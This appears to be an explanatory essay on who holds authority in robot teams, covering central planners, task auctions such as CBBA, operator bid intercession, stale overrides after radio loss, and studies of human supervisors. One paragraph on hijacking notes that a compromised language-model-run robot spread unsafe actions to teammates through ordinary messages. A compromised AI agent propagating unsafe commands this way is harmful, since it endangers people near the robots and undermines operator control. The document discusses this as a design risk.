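# Central override and negotiated authority in teams of robots

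## Who decides in a team of robots

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that work on a common task. Warehouses use such groups to move goods, and researchers have built others to search caves, patrol large areas and survey ground that people cannot easily reach. Each team needs an arrangement of authority, a rule for which person, program or robot makes each decision and whose choice prevails when two conflict. One controller can decide for every robot, or the robots can decide among themselves by exchanging messages. Most working systems mix the two, so their designers also have to specify the override, a command that replaces a decision a robot or the team has already made.

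### Four decisions in one rescue

A team searching a collapsed tunnel might consist of two walking robots, a drone and an operator, the person who supervises the robots and may send them commands. Before the robots move, somebody has to set the goal, such as finding survivors first and mapping gas leaks later. Somebody then has to decide which robot takes the left-hand branch, a choice that engineers call task allocation. Each robot also needs a route over the rubble, and a new one whenever the rubble shifts. Somebody must also be able to stop a robot, for example if a medic crawls into its path.

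Different parties can decide a team's goal, its tasks, how its robots move and when they stop. Each robot mostly controls its own movement, because remote commands can arrive too late. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, reports simulations in which a walking humanoid under fully remote control tolerated a constant network delay of only 3 milliseconds. The tolerable delay rose to 25 milliseconds when the fast feedback ran on the robot and the slower computation ran on a remote server. Wheeled robots tolerate longer delays, but one operator still cannot drive three of them at once.

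Robot teams differ in whether a person or the robots themselves allocate tasks. In the Subterranean Challenge, a contest that ended in 2021, robot teams searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest and allowed only one person per team to supervise and command the robots (*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, 2022). *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winning team's supervisor studied the shared map and gave each robot a task, which it then carried out alone. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports that the robots from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, allocated tasks by bidding for them, though the operator could mark a region as a priority or assign a task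 directly.

CSIRO's team tied for the top score and came second on a tie-breaker, the time of the last detection. That result gives little reason to prefer either arrangement, and because the teams used different machines, even a clear win would not have isolated the arrangement's effect. The CERBERUS supervisor began by telling each robot where to go and how to get there, and CSIRO's operator began by placing waypoints, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021). During the contest, both shifted to working mainly at the level of the team.

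### Centralised, negotiated and hybrid control

Under centralised control, one controller decides for all units and sends them orders. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) gives the example of warehouses in which a central planner routes hundreds of robots. Such a planner can compute the best plan for the whole team. However, *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) notes that centralised control creates a communication bottleneck and a single point of failure.

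Under negotiated authority, the robots decide among themselves who does what by exchanging bids, votes or plans. Researchers mostly use the wider term "decentralised", which *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies to teams whose robots decide independently on local information. Some of those teams don't negotiate, because each robot only reacts to what it senses. A decentralised team can grow without overloading a central computer, and no single breakdown disables it. However, its designers give up the best overall plan. They also give up the formal verification that industrial certifiers demand, a loss that *Facultative Swarming* criticises.

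Removing the central controller does not by itself make a team robust. *On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (2025) compares three central planners with four decentralised methods on the task of spreading robots over an area while keeping them in radio contact. The central planners reliably found solutions. One decentralised method, which had explicit rules for extending coverage and keeping the network connected, also did well and sometimes needed fewer robots than the central planners to cover the area. The other three lacked such rules and tended to get stuck or lose contact.

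In hybrid control, a centre sets goals or limits and the units negotiate or decide the rest. Nguyen and colleagues describe one version for robots whose planners are large language models. A central planner proposes actions, and each robot checks its own assignment and may ask for a revision. Across four simulated tasks, the hybrid succeeded more often than purely central or purely decentralised planning. The central planner alone overlooked conflicts between robots, while the decentralised planners spent many rounds of dialogue repeating similar proposals. The hybrid needed more calls to the language model, which take time on a real mission.

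### A centre need not be a person

Control of a robot team is central when one party decides for the whole team, whether that party is a human or a machine. *Multi-Robot Cooperative Autonomy on the Moon* (Rabideau, Russino and colleagues, 2025) describes NASA's CADRE mission, in which three small rovers and a base station are to explore a patch of lunar ground together. People on Earth supply a high-level goal, such as exploring a certain region. An election mechanism then picks one of the four machines as leader, favouring whichever is furthest from its heat and power limits. The leader plans for the whole team, and each machine carries out its own part of the plan.

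CADRE's task allocation is fully centralised, with no human involved. CSIRO's cave robots instead negotiate among themselves, with a person guiding the team. CADRE is still a design and has not yet operated on the Moon. *Exploring the Moon Will Require Rovers That Can Think for Themselves*, in Manufacturing Business Technology, gives late 2026 as the planned launch date.

### Kinds of override

Overrides differ in how much of a unit's own objective they leave standing. The table runs from the weakest effect to the strongest.

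| Override | In the rescue team | What the robot still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a limit or priority | The operator marks the east gallery as urgent | Which task to take and how to do it, under the new numbers |
| Vetoing a plan | The operator rejects a route under a cracked beam | Another way to reach the same objective |
| Reassigning a task | The operator gives the left-hand branch to the drone | How to carry out its new task for the same goal |
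| Replacing the goal | The robots leave the search and form a radio relay | How to serve the new goal |
| Steering directly | The operator drives one robot by hand | Nothing, apart from reflexes such as avoiding obstacles |

A weak override can still affect the whole team. A new priority may redirect all three robots within one round of planning, while direct steering takes over only one. Vetoes can also come from the robots, which send back the planner's proposals in the language-model hybrid.

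Designers often limit the weaker overrides as well. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. One of them, from a NASA standard, lets the operator change a system's configuration only within its safety and performance limits. The taxonomy lists such changes separately from override and shut-down, which share a category containing 11 requirements.

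A stop command ends a robot's objective without supplying another. It is easier to give well than a reassignment, because the operator only has to know that the robot should not go on, not what it should do instead. But it leaves open which safe state the robot should enter when it stops its task, such as parked, landed or hovering. A wheeled robot can brake, while a humanoid stopped mid-stride has to keep balancing and may need to step on the spot, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. The command also leaves open what happens to the work the robot leaves behind. CSIRO's robots exchanged their maps, so any of them could pick up a tunnel branch that another had left unfinished.

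The right to stop a robot and the right to restart it can also belong to different parties. An ISO standard that Mavridou and colleagues cite allows autonomous operation to resume after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. Software can hold the right to stop robots, too. If a CADRE rover reports a failed task, the leader stops every machine in the team and makes a new plan.

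### How MOSAIC arranges the levels

In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives one operator most of these overrides. They tested it with walking and wheeled robots in a mock search for lunar resources at a Swiss quarry. Every mission objective in MOSAIC is a "point of interest", a location paired with the result wanted there, such as a look around or a measurement of a rock. The operator can intervene at three levels.

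At the mission level, the operator acts on the whole team by creating, moving, changing, assigning or deleting points of interest. The robots otherwise choose among the points themselves. Each robot *r* scores each unclaimed point *p* from its current or predicted state *s* with a weighted sum:

*u*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *w* · *f*(*s*, *p*)

Here each *f* is a feature of the match between robot and point, and *w* is the weight on that feature. The score rises if the robot is suited to the type of work, and falls with distance and battery use. The robot discards any point with a negative score, and any point for which another robot has already registered a higher score. It then plans a few steps ahead, discounting the later steps, and claims the first point on its list.

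The weakest kind of override is for the operator to change the weights used to score each point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a point adds 10 to either of two robots' scores and each metre of travel subtracts 0.1. A robot 40 metres away scores 6 and one 60 metres away scores 4, so the nearer robot takes the job. If the operator doubles the travel penalty, the scores fall to 2 and −2, and the farther robot is no longer a candidate. Something similar happened in the quarry, where the team saw its wheeled robot slip on wet soil and raised the penalty on long drives. After that, the robot favoured points close to where it already stood.

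At the task level, the operator acts on one robot and can send it to a particular position, trigger a prepared behaviour such as digging a small trench, or disable some of its actions. A person also has a form of veto over MOSAIC's rock detector, which only proposes candidates and leaves a person to decide whether a rock is worth measuring.

At the driver level, the operator moves the robot's body or arm directly, and the robot has no task of its own. Obstacle avoidance may stay active, but it can only restrain motion that the operator commands.

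MOSAIC is therefore an uneven hybrid. The robots choose their objectives, but a central handler at mission control keeps the list of points and the record of claims. In the published control loop, a robot that loses contact with the handler cannot claim its next objective. Oberacker and colleagues plan to decentralise the list so that the team can work through longer communication blackouts.

In the final 40-minute run of the field trial, the robots completed 14 of 17 measurement tasks. The team's autonomy ratio, which compares time spent working alone with time taken up by teleoperation and troubleshooting, was 86%. Yet the operator was busy for 78.2% of the time: 31.4% on teleoperation, 27.3% on active monitoring and 19.5% on troubleshooting. Part of this work arose because water had damaged the only scout that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to place points by hand.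 According to the paper's abstract, this robot failed during the mission, but according to the detailed account it was lost before the final run. The trial is therefore good evidence that a team can plan around a missing robot, but weaker evidence that it can cope with losing one partway through a mission.

### Three measures

Responsiveness is the time between an event and the resulting change in behaviour. In a centralised team, this includes the time to message the controller, make a decision and send back an order. Nguyen and colleagues cite a simulation of humanoid football in which robots took 5.1 seconds to change roles under central coordination and 2.3 seconds when they decided the roles among themselves. A human controller also needs time to notice the event. An operator who is steadying one robot's arm may not see what the other robots are reporting, and Oberacker and colleagues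 want to reduce the operator's workload largely for this reason.

Robustness is a team's ability to keep working after a unit, a link or a controller fails. A team can handle one of these failures well and another badly. The football robots maintained their performance with more than half of their messages lost. MOSAIC coped without one of its scouts but depends on its central handler. CADRE is designed to handle the loss of a controller by passing the leader's role to another machine, but this takes time because all machines stop the tasks that the old leader started, acknowledge the new one and wait for its plan.

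Resistance to hijacking is a measure of how little an attacker gains from one successful intrusion, regardless of how hard the intrusion is. Nobody attacked MOSAIC in the quarry, but its design suggests what an attacker could gain from a system of this type. An intruder at mission control could command every robot at all three levels, down to the steering. An intruder on a single robot would control that robot and could also register false scores that keep the others away from certain points. Negotiation does not confine the damage to one robot either. Nguyen and colleagues cite work on robots run by language models in which one compromised robot spread unsafe actions to its teammates through ordinary messages.

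## Robots that bid for tasks, and an operator who can overrule the bids

MOSAIC's robots claim their objectives from a central list, and a robot that cannot reach the list cannot take on new work. Auctions let a team do without such a list. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described an early auction scheme for networks of computers. A machine with work to hand out announces it, other machines bid, and the announcing machine awards the contract.

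### Announcement, bid and award

In the Contract Net, any machine with a task to hand out becomes the manager of that task. It announces the task with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Each idle machine ranks the announcements it has received and bids for the task that suits it best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the winner, which becomes the contractor. These roles last only as long as the task, and a contractor can become a manager too by splitting its task and auctioning off the parts.

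Smith's example is a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. A machine with plenty of computing power but no sensors acts as a manager. It announces that it needs signal data from its area, and only machines with a sensor in that area may bid. Each bidder gives priority to nearby managers because short-distance communication causes fewer problems, so it waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline to send its position and a list of its sensors. For good coverage, the manager picks bidders that are spread over the area and have a mix of sensor types. A contract therefore requires both sides to choose each other, and they use different criteria.

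Smith also gave managers some powers of override. A termination message ends a contract and all its outstanding subcontracts. A manager that already knows which machine it wants can skip the auction and send a "directed award". The machine may refuse the award but must give a reason, such as not meeting the conditions for the task. A machine that wins an auction may not refuse, because its bid was binding.

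A machine that wins several auctions does the jobs in the order it received the awards. Smith saw that an urgent job could wait behind a trivial one, and was still looking for criteria for letting one job displace another. A single priority number did not seem enough for ranking announced tasks, because it works only if all the machines use the same measure of importance.

The Contract Net handles the loss of a contractor well because the manager can detect the failure and announce the job again. The loss of a manager is harder to repair because, although other managers can keep holding auctions, no other machine is assigned to follow up the jobs the lost manager had given out.

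### Bidding without an auctioneer

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) runs an auction without a manager. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents it as a method for fleets of autonomous vehicles. Each robot keeps its own record of the auction and compares it with its neighbours' records until they agree. The record lists the highest known bid for every task, the robot that made it, and the time of the last news from each teammate. Each robot also keeps a bundle, which lists its tasks in the order it added them, and a path, which lists them in the order it will carry them out.

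The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the first, each robot builds its bundle alone. It considers every task that it has not yet taken and works out the marginal gain, the amount by which the task would raise the total score of its path. If *S*(*p*) is the score of the current path *p*, the marginal gain of task *j* is

*c*(*j*) = max over *n* of *S*(*p* with *j* inserted at position *n*) − *S*(*p*)

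The robot tries the task at each position in the path and bids the best result. It discards any task for which it knows of a higher bid, adds the remaining task with its highest bid to its bundle, and repeats the calculation with the longer path. It stops when the bundle is full or it can no longer outbid anyone.

In the second phase, neighbouring robots exchange records, and each robot updates its own record wherever it learns of a higher bid. A robot that finds it has been outbid for a task releases that task and every task it added to its bundle afterwards. Suppose a drone has added chambers 1, 2 and 3 of a cave to its bundle, in that order, and another robot outbids it for chamber 2. The drone must also release chamber 3, because it calculated that bid assuming it would visit chamber 2. It keeps chamber 1 and starts bidding again to fill the freed space.

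Choi and colleagues proved that the robots will reach an assignment in which no two robots hold the same task and the total score is at least half the best possible. Both guarantees require "diminishing marginal gain", meaning that a task must never become more valuable to a robot because the robot has taken on other tasks.

That condition is easy to break. Suppose two survivors lie in the same distant room, reaching each one earns 10 points, and the trip subtracts 8. The first survivor adds 2 points to a robot's score, but the second adds 10 because the score already includes the trip. With scores like these, robots can keep outbidding each other without ever settling.

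The robots must also be able to pass messages across the whole team, directly or through one another. No robot can beat the highest bid in the team, so each robot accepts that bid once it reaches them. They then agree on the next highest bid in the same way, and so on. If four robots stand in a line along a tunnel and each can reach only its neighbours, a message needs three exchanges to get from one end to the other. Agreeing on eight tasks could therefore take up to 24 exchanges, although the robots will often settle several bids at once. If the two middle robots lose contact, each half of the team can pick its own winner for the same task.

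Robots with different maps are still guaranteed to agree on who takes which task, because they only compare bids. The guarantee about the quality of that assignment also requires the information behind the bids to be accurate.

### Eleven against eighteen

An auction can miss the assignment with the highest total value. For example, robots A and B may each take one task. A values task 1 at 10 and task 2 at 9, while B values task 1 at 9 and task 2 at 1.

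Both robots bid for task 1, and A wins it by 10 points to 9. B then takes task 2 for 1 point, for a team total of 11. A central planner would give task 1 to B and task 2 to A, for a total of 18. A would lose only 1 point by taking task 2 instead of task 1, whereas B loses 8. The auction doesn't account for this difference because it compares only the robots' scores for the same task.

The auction's result of 11 is 61% of the optimum, above the guaranteed 50%. When each robot takes one task, the 50% limit follows from the auction settling the highest remaining score first, here A on task 1. That choice can rule out at most two pairings from the best plan, one with the same robot and one with the same task. Neither can score higher than the chosen pairing, or the auction would have settled it first. The best plan can therefore be worth at most twice the auction's result. Small changes to the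 example's scores bring the result close to that limit. If A scored the tasks at 10 and 9.9, and B scored them at 9.9 and 0, the auction would produce 10 points and the planner 19.8.

To do better, the planner needs all four values, and it has to send each robot its assignment. In plain CBBA, A never shares its value of 9 for task 2, because it does not bid for that task. The number of values the planner needs grows quickly with the size of the problem. Four robots and 50 tasks produce 200 values, and if a robot's score also depends on which tasks it combines, each robot has 1,225 possible pairs to value as well. The planner could instead calculate the scores itself from the robots' positions, batteries and equipment, but then its model of each robot has to be accurate.

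The planner is not necessarily slower than bidding. In the tunnel, if it runs on the robot at one end of the line, the values take three exchanges to reach it and the orders take three to return. That makes six exchanges, compared with a possible 24 for bidding, though the planner's messages are longer and its calculation takes time. The main drawback is that every robot then depends on one machine and on the links to it.

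Some designs call on a planner only when negotiation fails. In *GLocal*, Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues simulated teams that start from a central plan and lose robots during the mission. The first robot to notice a failure offers the lost robot's tasks to the others, which reply with a measure of their willingness based on equipment and distance. If even one task remains unclaimed, the team asks the central planner to reallocate all the unfinished work. These missions finished sooner than missions that relied on the planner alone, and Frasheri and colleagues attribute this to fewer calls to the planner.

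GLocal's rule would not have helped robots A and B. Both tasks had takers, so the team would have had no reason to call the planner and would have kept its 11 points. A task that no robot will take is far easier for the team to detect than a poor allocation, which only someone who sees all the values can recognise.

### An operator who bids for the robots

An operator may also know things that no robot's score reflects. Plain CBBA cannot incorporate such knowledge during the auction, so an operator who wants to use it has to take control of the robots. In *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025) instead let the operator take part in the auction through bid intercession, which allows one party to submit a bid on behalf of another. The method grew out of Guillet's 2023 master's thesis, *Consensus-Based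 Auction Methods with Bid Intercession for SAR* (search and rescue).

Every bid carries its sender's priority level, which in the paper is 0 for robots and 1 for the operator. When two bids for the same robot and task conflict, the robots keep the one with the higher priority. The auction then compares the different robots' remaining bids by value alone, so the operator's priority does not by itself win a robot the task. If the operator raised a robot's bid from 6 to 7, the 7 would replace the 6 but still lose to another robot's bid of 10.

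Guillet and colleagues illustrate the method with a delivery of medical supplies after an earthquake. Ground robot A bids 10, drone B bids 6 and drone C bids 8, so A, which is closest, would win. The operator knows that aftershocks have weakened the building and that A is heavy enough to weaken it further. A power line has also fallen across A's route, and the robots' sensors have not detected it. The operator can choose one drone or favour both.

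| | Robots' own bids | Operator replaces B's bid | Operator multiplies both drones' bids by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ground robot) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B (drone) | 6 | 11 | 60 |
| C (drone) | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Winner | A | B | C |

Replacing B's bid with 11 effectively reassigns the task by hand. Multiplying both drones' bids leaves more to the team, because the operator in practice rules out only the ground robot, and the drones' bids still determine which of them gets the task. C is better placed and wins. The operator needs to send the new bid to only one robot, since the robots pass it on with their other records.

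The method can also improve the result in the earlier example. If an operator replaced A's bid of 10 for task 1 with a 5, B would win task 1 with its bid of 9 and A would take task 2 for 9, giving 18 points. The operator could work this out because Guillet and colleagues have each robot pass on a table of bids for every combination of robot and task, and a second table of priority levels. The first table includes A's bid of 9 for task 2, which plain CBBA never transmits. For 50 tasks and four robots, each table has 200 entries. An auction with intercession therefore shares much of the information that a central planner would need, which makes the messages larger.

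Bid intercession is less suited to keeping a robot from taking a task. The published rule does not let a higher-priority bid of zero replace a robot's own bid, apparently because zero stands for the absence of a bid. An operator who wants to keep robot A away from the building can give it a very small bid, but that bid still wins if no other robot bids for the task. A dependable veto would need an addition to the rule.

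The robots cannot refuse a task. A robot without the right equipment bids zero, but a positive bid from the operator would replace that zero and could win. In Smith's protocol, a machine could send back an unsuitable directed award with a reason. Because these robots cannot, the operator or the operator's software has to know what each robot can do.

The order of authority is less clear when two people have the same priority level. Guillet and colleagues assume that some consistent rule breaks ties, and let the designer choose it. The choice also affects a single operator who wants to revise an earlier bid, because the new bid has the same priority level as the old one. The operator could lower a bid under a rule that favours the newer bid, but not under one that favours the larger bid.

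Guillet and colleagues argue that their version keeps CBBA's guarantee of agreement because intercession changes only the scores, not the consensus process. This is reasonable as long as the operator's bids meet the same condition as the robots' own. A fixed bid and a constant multiple of a robot's bid both meet it. The operator may break it by raising a robot's bid for one task because the robot has just accepted another. The robots also cannot finish an auction while the operator keeps changing the bids.

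The guarantee about quality becomes harder to interpret because it now refers to a total that includes the operator's numbers. When C wins the delivery with a bid of 80, the allocation is the best available by that total, but by the robots' own scores it is worth 8 when 10 was possible. The allocation is an improvement only if the operator is right about the building.

A numerical bid also leaves out the reason behind it. The bid of 11 sends B to the survivors but gives the robots no information about the power line. If the next task lies along the same street, A will bid for it as before, and the operator will have to step in again. In the *Aerial* framework, drones bid for goals under the Contract Net and human operators consent to the allocation. The framework is designed around a similar concern, that purely numerical bids cannot fully convey human preferences in complex situations, so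 it accepts more subjective feedback from operators. It also filters the bids that operators see, to avoid flooding them.

### A test with a software operator

Guillet and colleagues tested bid intercession in a simulation with four robots and 50 tasks on a grid of 20 by 20 points. Each task began with a trip to a site, which any robot could make. On arrival, the robot might discover a second job, either an observation or a delivery of supplies. Each robot could do only one of these two kinds of job and had to leave the other kind for a teammate. The robots knew about five sites at the start and learned of the other 45 during the run.

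The operator was a software agent that could foresee which second job, if any, awaited at a site. It entered very high bids for every robot able to do both jobs. Guillet and colleagues varied how often it stepped in, from 0% of tasks (equivalent to plain CBBA) to 100%, in steps of 10%. They also varied the mixes of jobs and robots, and ran ten task schedules for each combination, for a total of 880 runs.

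The main measure was delay, the time between the discovery of a task and its completion. When the software operator stepped in every time, the total delay on the second jobs fell by between 66.6% and 84.9% compared with plain CBBA. The robots took longer to reach some sites because they chose sites where they could finish the work over nearer ones. The gain outweighed this loss in three of the four mixes of jobs, where the total delay fell by between 23.6% and 30%. The robots travelled about as far as before.

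In the fourth, very uneven mix, ten sites had no second job, 39 had a job of one type and one had a job of the other type. Total delay was 17.2% lower under plain CBBA than under full intervention. The operator's bids reserved nearly all the work for robots with the skill for the more common job. Where only one robot had that skill, it worked almost alone. The delay in reaching sites rose by 460%.

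The software operator had followed its rule correctly in those runs. The rule only matched robots to second jobs and could not detect when half the team was idle. A person watching the screen might have noticed and stopped intervening, but the simulation cannot show whether people would.

The number of messages also rose roughly in line with the rate of intervention, and was lowest under plain CBBA. Guillet and colleagues give no percentage for the rise. The count understates the extra communication load, because each message now includes the two tables of bids and priority levels.

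The results are good evidence that an auction can use better information without being redesigned. They are weaker evidence for human oversight, since the simulated operator had accurate foresight and could attend to every task. Experiments with human operators have to account for mistakes and limited attention.

### When the last bid outlives the link

The simulation also left out loss of contact with the operator. Guillet and colleagues state that, under their rule, the operator's last bid would stay in force because no robot has the priority level to replace it. If a robot recalculates its own score, it produces a bid at level 0, and every robot in the team keeps the operator's older bid at level 1. Robots can still pass the operator's bid to teammates along with their other records, so it can reach a robot that was out of the operator's range from the beginning.

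The operator would sometimes want a command to stay in force after the radio fails. The building is still unstable, and a team that returned to its own bids would send the heavy ground robot towards it. If commands lapsed when the link was lost, the operator's influence would also depend on the quality of the radio signal.

Problems arise when circumstances change after the operator loses contact. Suppose the operator has multiplied the drones' bids by ten, C has won a delivery with 80, and the link then fails. C now meets a strong headwind, and its own score for the delivery drops from 8 to 3. If the operator were still in contact, a new auction would give the task to B, which would bid 60 against C's 30. Without contact, C's old bid of 80 stands and C keeps the task. Even if C crashed, its bid would remain on record, because nothing in the published rule removes it.

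An obvious remedy is to give each of the operator's bids an expiry time, after which the robots ignore it. This is easier in an auction than in many other forms of command, because the robots can calculate their own scores at any time and use them to choose tasks once the operator's bid has expired.

Letting the operator's bids expire would still have led to a bad result in the example. Without those bids, A would bid 10, B 6 and C 3. A would win and set off past the fallen power line, although it was the one robot the operator wanted to keep away. If the outdated bid stayed in force, the job would remain with a struggling drone.

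A better solution would be to send the robots the operator's rule as well as its result. If they had been told to multiply any drone's bid for this task by ten, they could have applied the rule to their latest scores without further help, and B would have won with 60. Guillet and colleagues mention weighted or conditional rules of intercession as a possible refinement but do not develop them. Such a rule still needs to expire, because the operator's reason for it may disappear, but it can safely last longer than a fixed number because its result changes with the robots' own situation.

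The right lifetime for a bid depends on what the operator knew. A warning about an unstable building may hold for days, while a request to hurry to one survivor can be out of date within minutes, so a single expiry time would not suit both. The operator's software could instead renew each bid automatically while the link works, and the robots could drop a bid after missing several renewals in a row. A brief loss of signal would then not make the team change its plans and change them back. The renewals would add more messages to a system where intervention already increases traffic.

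The robots would also have to agree on the time. If one robot's clock runs slow, it may forward a bid that its neighbours have already dropped. Each bid should therefore carry the exact time at which it expires, so that a robot can reject an old bid however late it arrives. Small differences between clocks would still leave the robots with conflicting records for a while, and two of them might believe they had won the same task. Smith assumed synchronised clocks for the deadlines in the Contract Net, and noted that a late bid would at worst lead to a poorer choice of contractor. When the deadline governs an override, a timing error can also put a robot back on a route that the operator had ruled out.

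The Contract Net's deadlines would not solve the problem, because they limit the time for submitting bids, and awards have no expiry time. A manager can cancel a contract with a termination message, but the message has to reach the contractor. The published rule for bid intercession does not even include a command for withdrawing a bid and returning the decision to the robot. An operator who is still in contact can copy the robot's own score into a new bid, assuming that the tie-breaking rule favours newer bids, but must copy it again whenever the score changes.

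Later publications from the same group treat loss of contact as an open problem. In a doctoral summary with the same title as the joint paper, Guillet (2025) lists as future work how the system behaves when communication fails and the risk that a team comes to rely too heavily on its operator. *Solving Organizational Multi-Robot Task Allocation Problems with Consensus-based Auctions* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2026) includes loss of communication among the conditions that an allocation method should handle. It presents new auctions that also respect the roles robots hold within an organisation. Guillet, Grand and colleagues also want to involve the operator in drawing up plans and repair strategies.

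As an alternative to expiry, a designer could use roles of that kind to name one robot as deputy and raise its priority level when the operator falls silent, so that a robot on the scene could cancel an outdated bid. The team would need a reliable way to tell that the link was lost, because a deputy that took over too early would overrule an operator who was still working.

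## When an operator's intervention helps

Guillet and colleagues tested bid intercession with a software operator. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), Cummings, How and colleagues tested what human operators can add. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that divided their work by auction, using CBBA. The mission was to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

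### What the operator could change

The team consisted of a drone with rotors, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, and the vehicles decided which of them would do each task, when, and by what route. The operator also labelled every target as hostile, friendly or unknown and gave it a priority. Each missile launch needed the operator's approval. The vehicles handled refuelling entirely by themselves.

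An operator who disliked the vehicles' search pattern could create a search task anywhere on the map, which made the vehicles reallocate their work. New plans took effect only after the operator approved them. A comparison screen showed the current schedule beside the proposed one, and the operator could drag in a task that the proposal had left out. Unlike a robot under bid intercession, the planner could reject this request, and it removed the task again if the team lacked the time or fuel for it or had more important tasks to do.

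The vehicles could agree on a plan for ten tasks in less than a second, and could carry on with an approved plan if they lost the link to the operator. Their weakness was that they did not look far ahead. They divided the map into cells and gave each cell a probability *p* of hiding an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observed a fraction *f* of a cell, the probability became

*p*(new) = *p* · (1 − *f*)

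If a cell had a 40% chance of hiding a target, that chance fell to 20% once a vehicle had seen half of the cell. It could rise again, because a target might move in from a neighbouring cell. A vehicle with time to spare took the path most likely to reveal new targets, but it considered only the next four waypoints, because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. An unsearched corner farther away did not affect its choice, although a person could see that corner on the map.

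Participants trained for about half an hour and then ran three ten-minute missions. A flashing button and a sound announced a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The planner could usually produce a new plan every ten seconds, but the experimenters held plans back to keep the intervals fixed. For comparison, another operator ran nine missions at each interval, accepted every plan and never created a search task.

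### More targets found, but no better tracking

The participants in the analysis changed about 30% of the proposed plans. They found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator, and at least 20% more at every prompt interval. They also searched up to 30% more area, but only when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. At 120 seconds, the difference in area was not significant.

The gap closed because the obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground when the prompts came less often. Cummings and colleagues think this happened because vehicles searched only when they had no other work. A new tracking or attack task could not reach them until the operator approved the next plan, so a longer interval left them more time to search. Some of the participants' lead at the shorter intervals may therefore have come from the planner having to replan too often. The participants also did worse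 on both area and targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds.

With prompts every 120 seconds, participants still found more targets without covering more ground. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to better judgement about when to return to an area and when to abandon a plan. The targets moved, so an area that was empty early in the mission might hold one later.

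Participants made no measurable difference to tracking. The vehicles kept track of known targets between 79% and 99% of the time by calculating when each one needed another visit, and an operator could help only indirectly, by finding targets the vehicles had lost. The number of hostile targets destroyed did not improve either. Once the operator had labelled a target as hostile, the armed drone followed it under a fixed rule until the order to fire arrived, which left little for a person to improve. The system still required human approval for every launch.

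### Nine participants out of 31

These results come from only nine of the 31 participants. Cummings and colleagues used statistical clustering to pick out those who reviewed plans when prompted, as instructed, and left out the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The nine also performed significantly better than the rest. They played more video games than average and had no military experience, so skill or attitude may explain part of their success.

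The selection could account for the whole benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the obedient operator found 10 targets per mission, the nine found 15 each and the other 22 found 8 each. The nine would be 50% ahead of the obedient operator, but the average for all 31 would be 10.03, practically no gain. The published comparison leaves out the 22, so their actual effect is unknown. Cummings and colleagues do cite their earlier paper, *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010), for evidence that operators who refuse to work with the automation can make the system perform worse and increase their own workload.

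Relying on one person for the whole comparison group is a smaller problem. Accepting a plan takes no judgement, so one person can reasonably represent a planner that nobody corrects. But the mission also involved identifying targets, and 27 missions by one person do not show how much people vary at that task. So much practice probably helped the obedient operator, which would make the participants' lead more impressive.

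A harder problem is that the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing plans from the effect of creating search tasks, because the participants could do both and the obedient operator did neither. Operators who accepted every plan but directed the vehicles towards unsearched areas might have done just as well.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that some people can improve a search by vehicles that plan only a short way ahead, but it does not establish that human guidance helps in general. It also does not show that 30% is a good rate of disagreement, because Cummings and colleagues did not assign people to change more or fewer plans. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) is an exploratory study of how people with varying expertise take in information and decide when to intervene.

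Operators can also correct the planner's scoring instead of its individual plans. Planners usually score plans with weights their designers fixed in advance. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues studied letting the operator change what the planner tries to achieve. Such a change also affects later plans, as when MOSAIC's team raised the penalty on long drives.

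### How many robots one person can supervise

The nine participants were busy for an average of 44% of the mission, not counting the time they spent monitoring the screen. This is well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop. Measured the same way, MOSAIC's operator was busy 50.9% of the time. The 44% average covers only the best performers, and the others may have found the work harder.

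An operator's workload limits a team more when every robot needs individual attention. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people ran simulated rescue missions with two, four, six and eight robots. Each team had eight minutes to bring 22 tokens out of a building laid out as a maze. The operator dealt with one robot at a time, setting its destination, correcting its route and completing a visual search before it could pick up a token. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside when time ran out.

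The number of tokens peaked at about six robots, while the number of lost robots kept rising with team size. Teams of four to six scored best. An operator with eight robots could have left two outside and matched a six-robot team, but only three participants held robots back this way. Most sent in too many and then spent the last minute trying to get them out.

A program that tells the operator which robot to attend to next might prevent such mistakes. Crandall and colleagues tested this idea and concluded that the program should guide operators without dictating to them, because small changes in the situation can make its predictions wrong.

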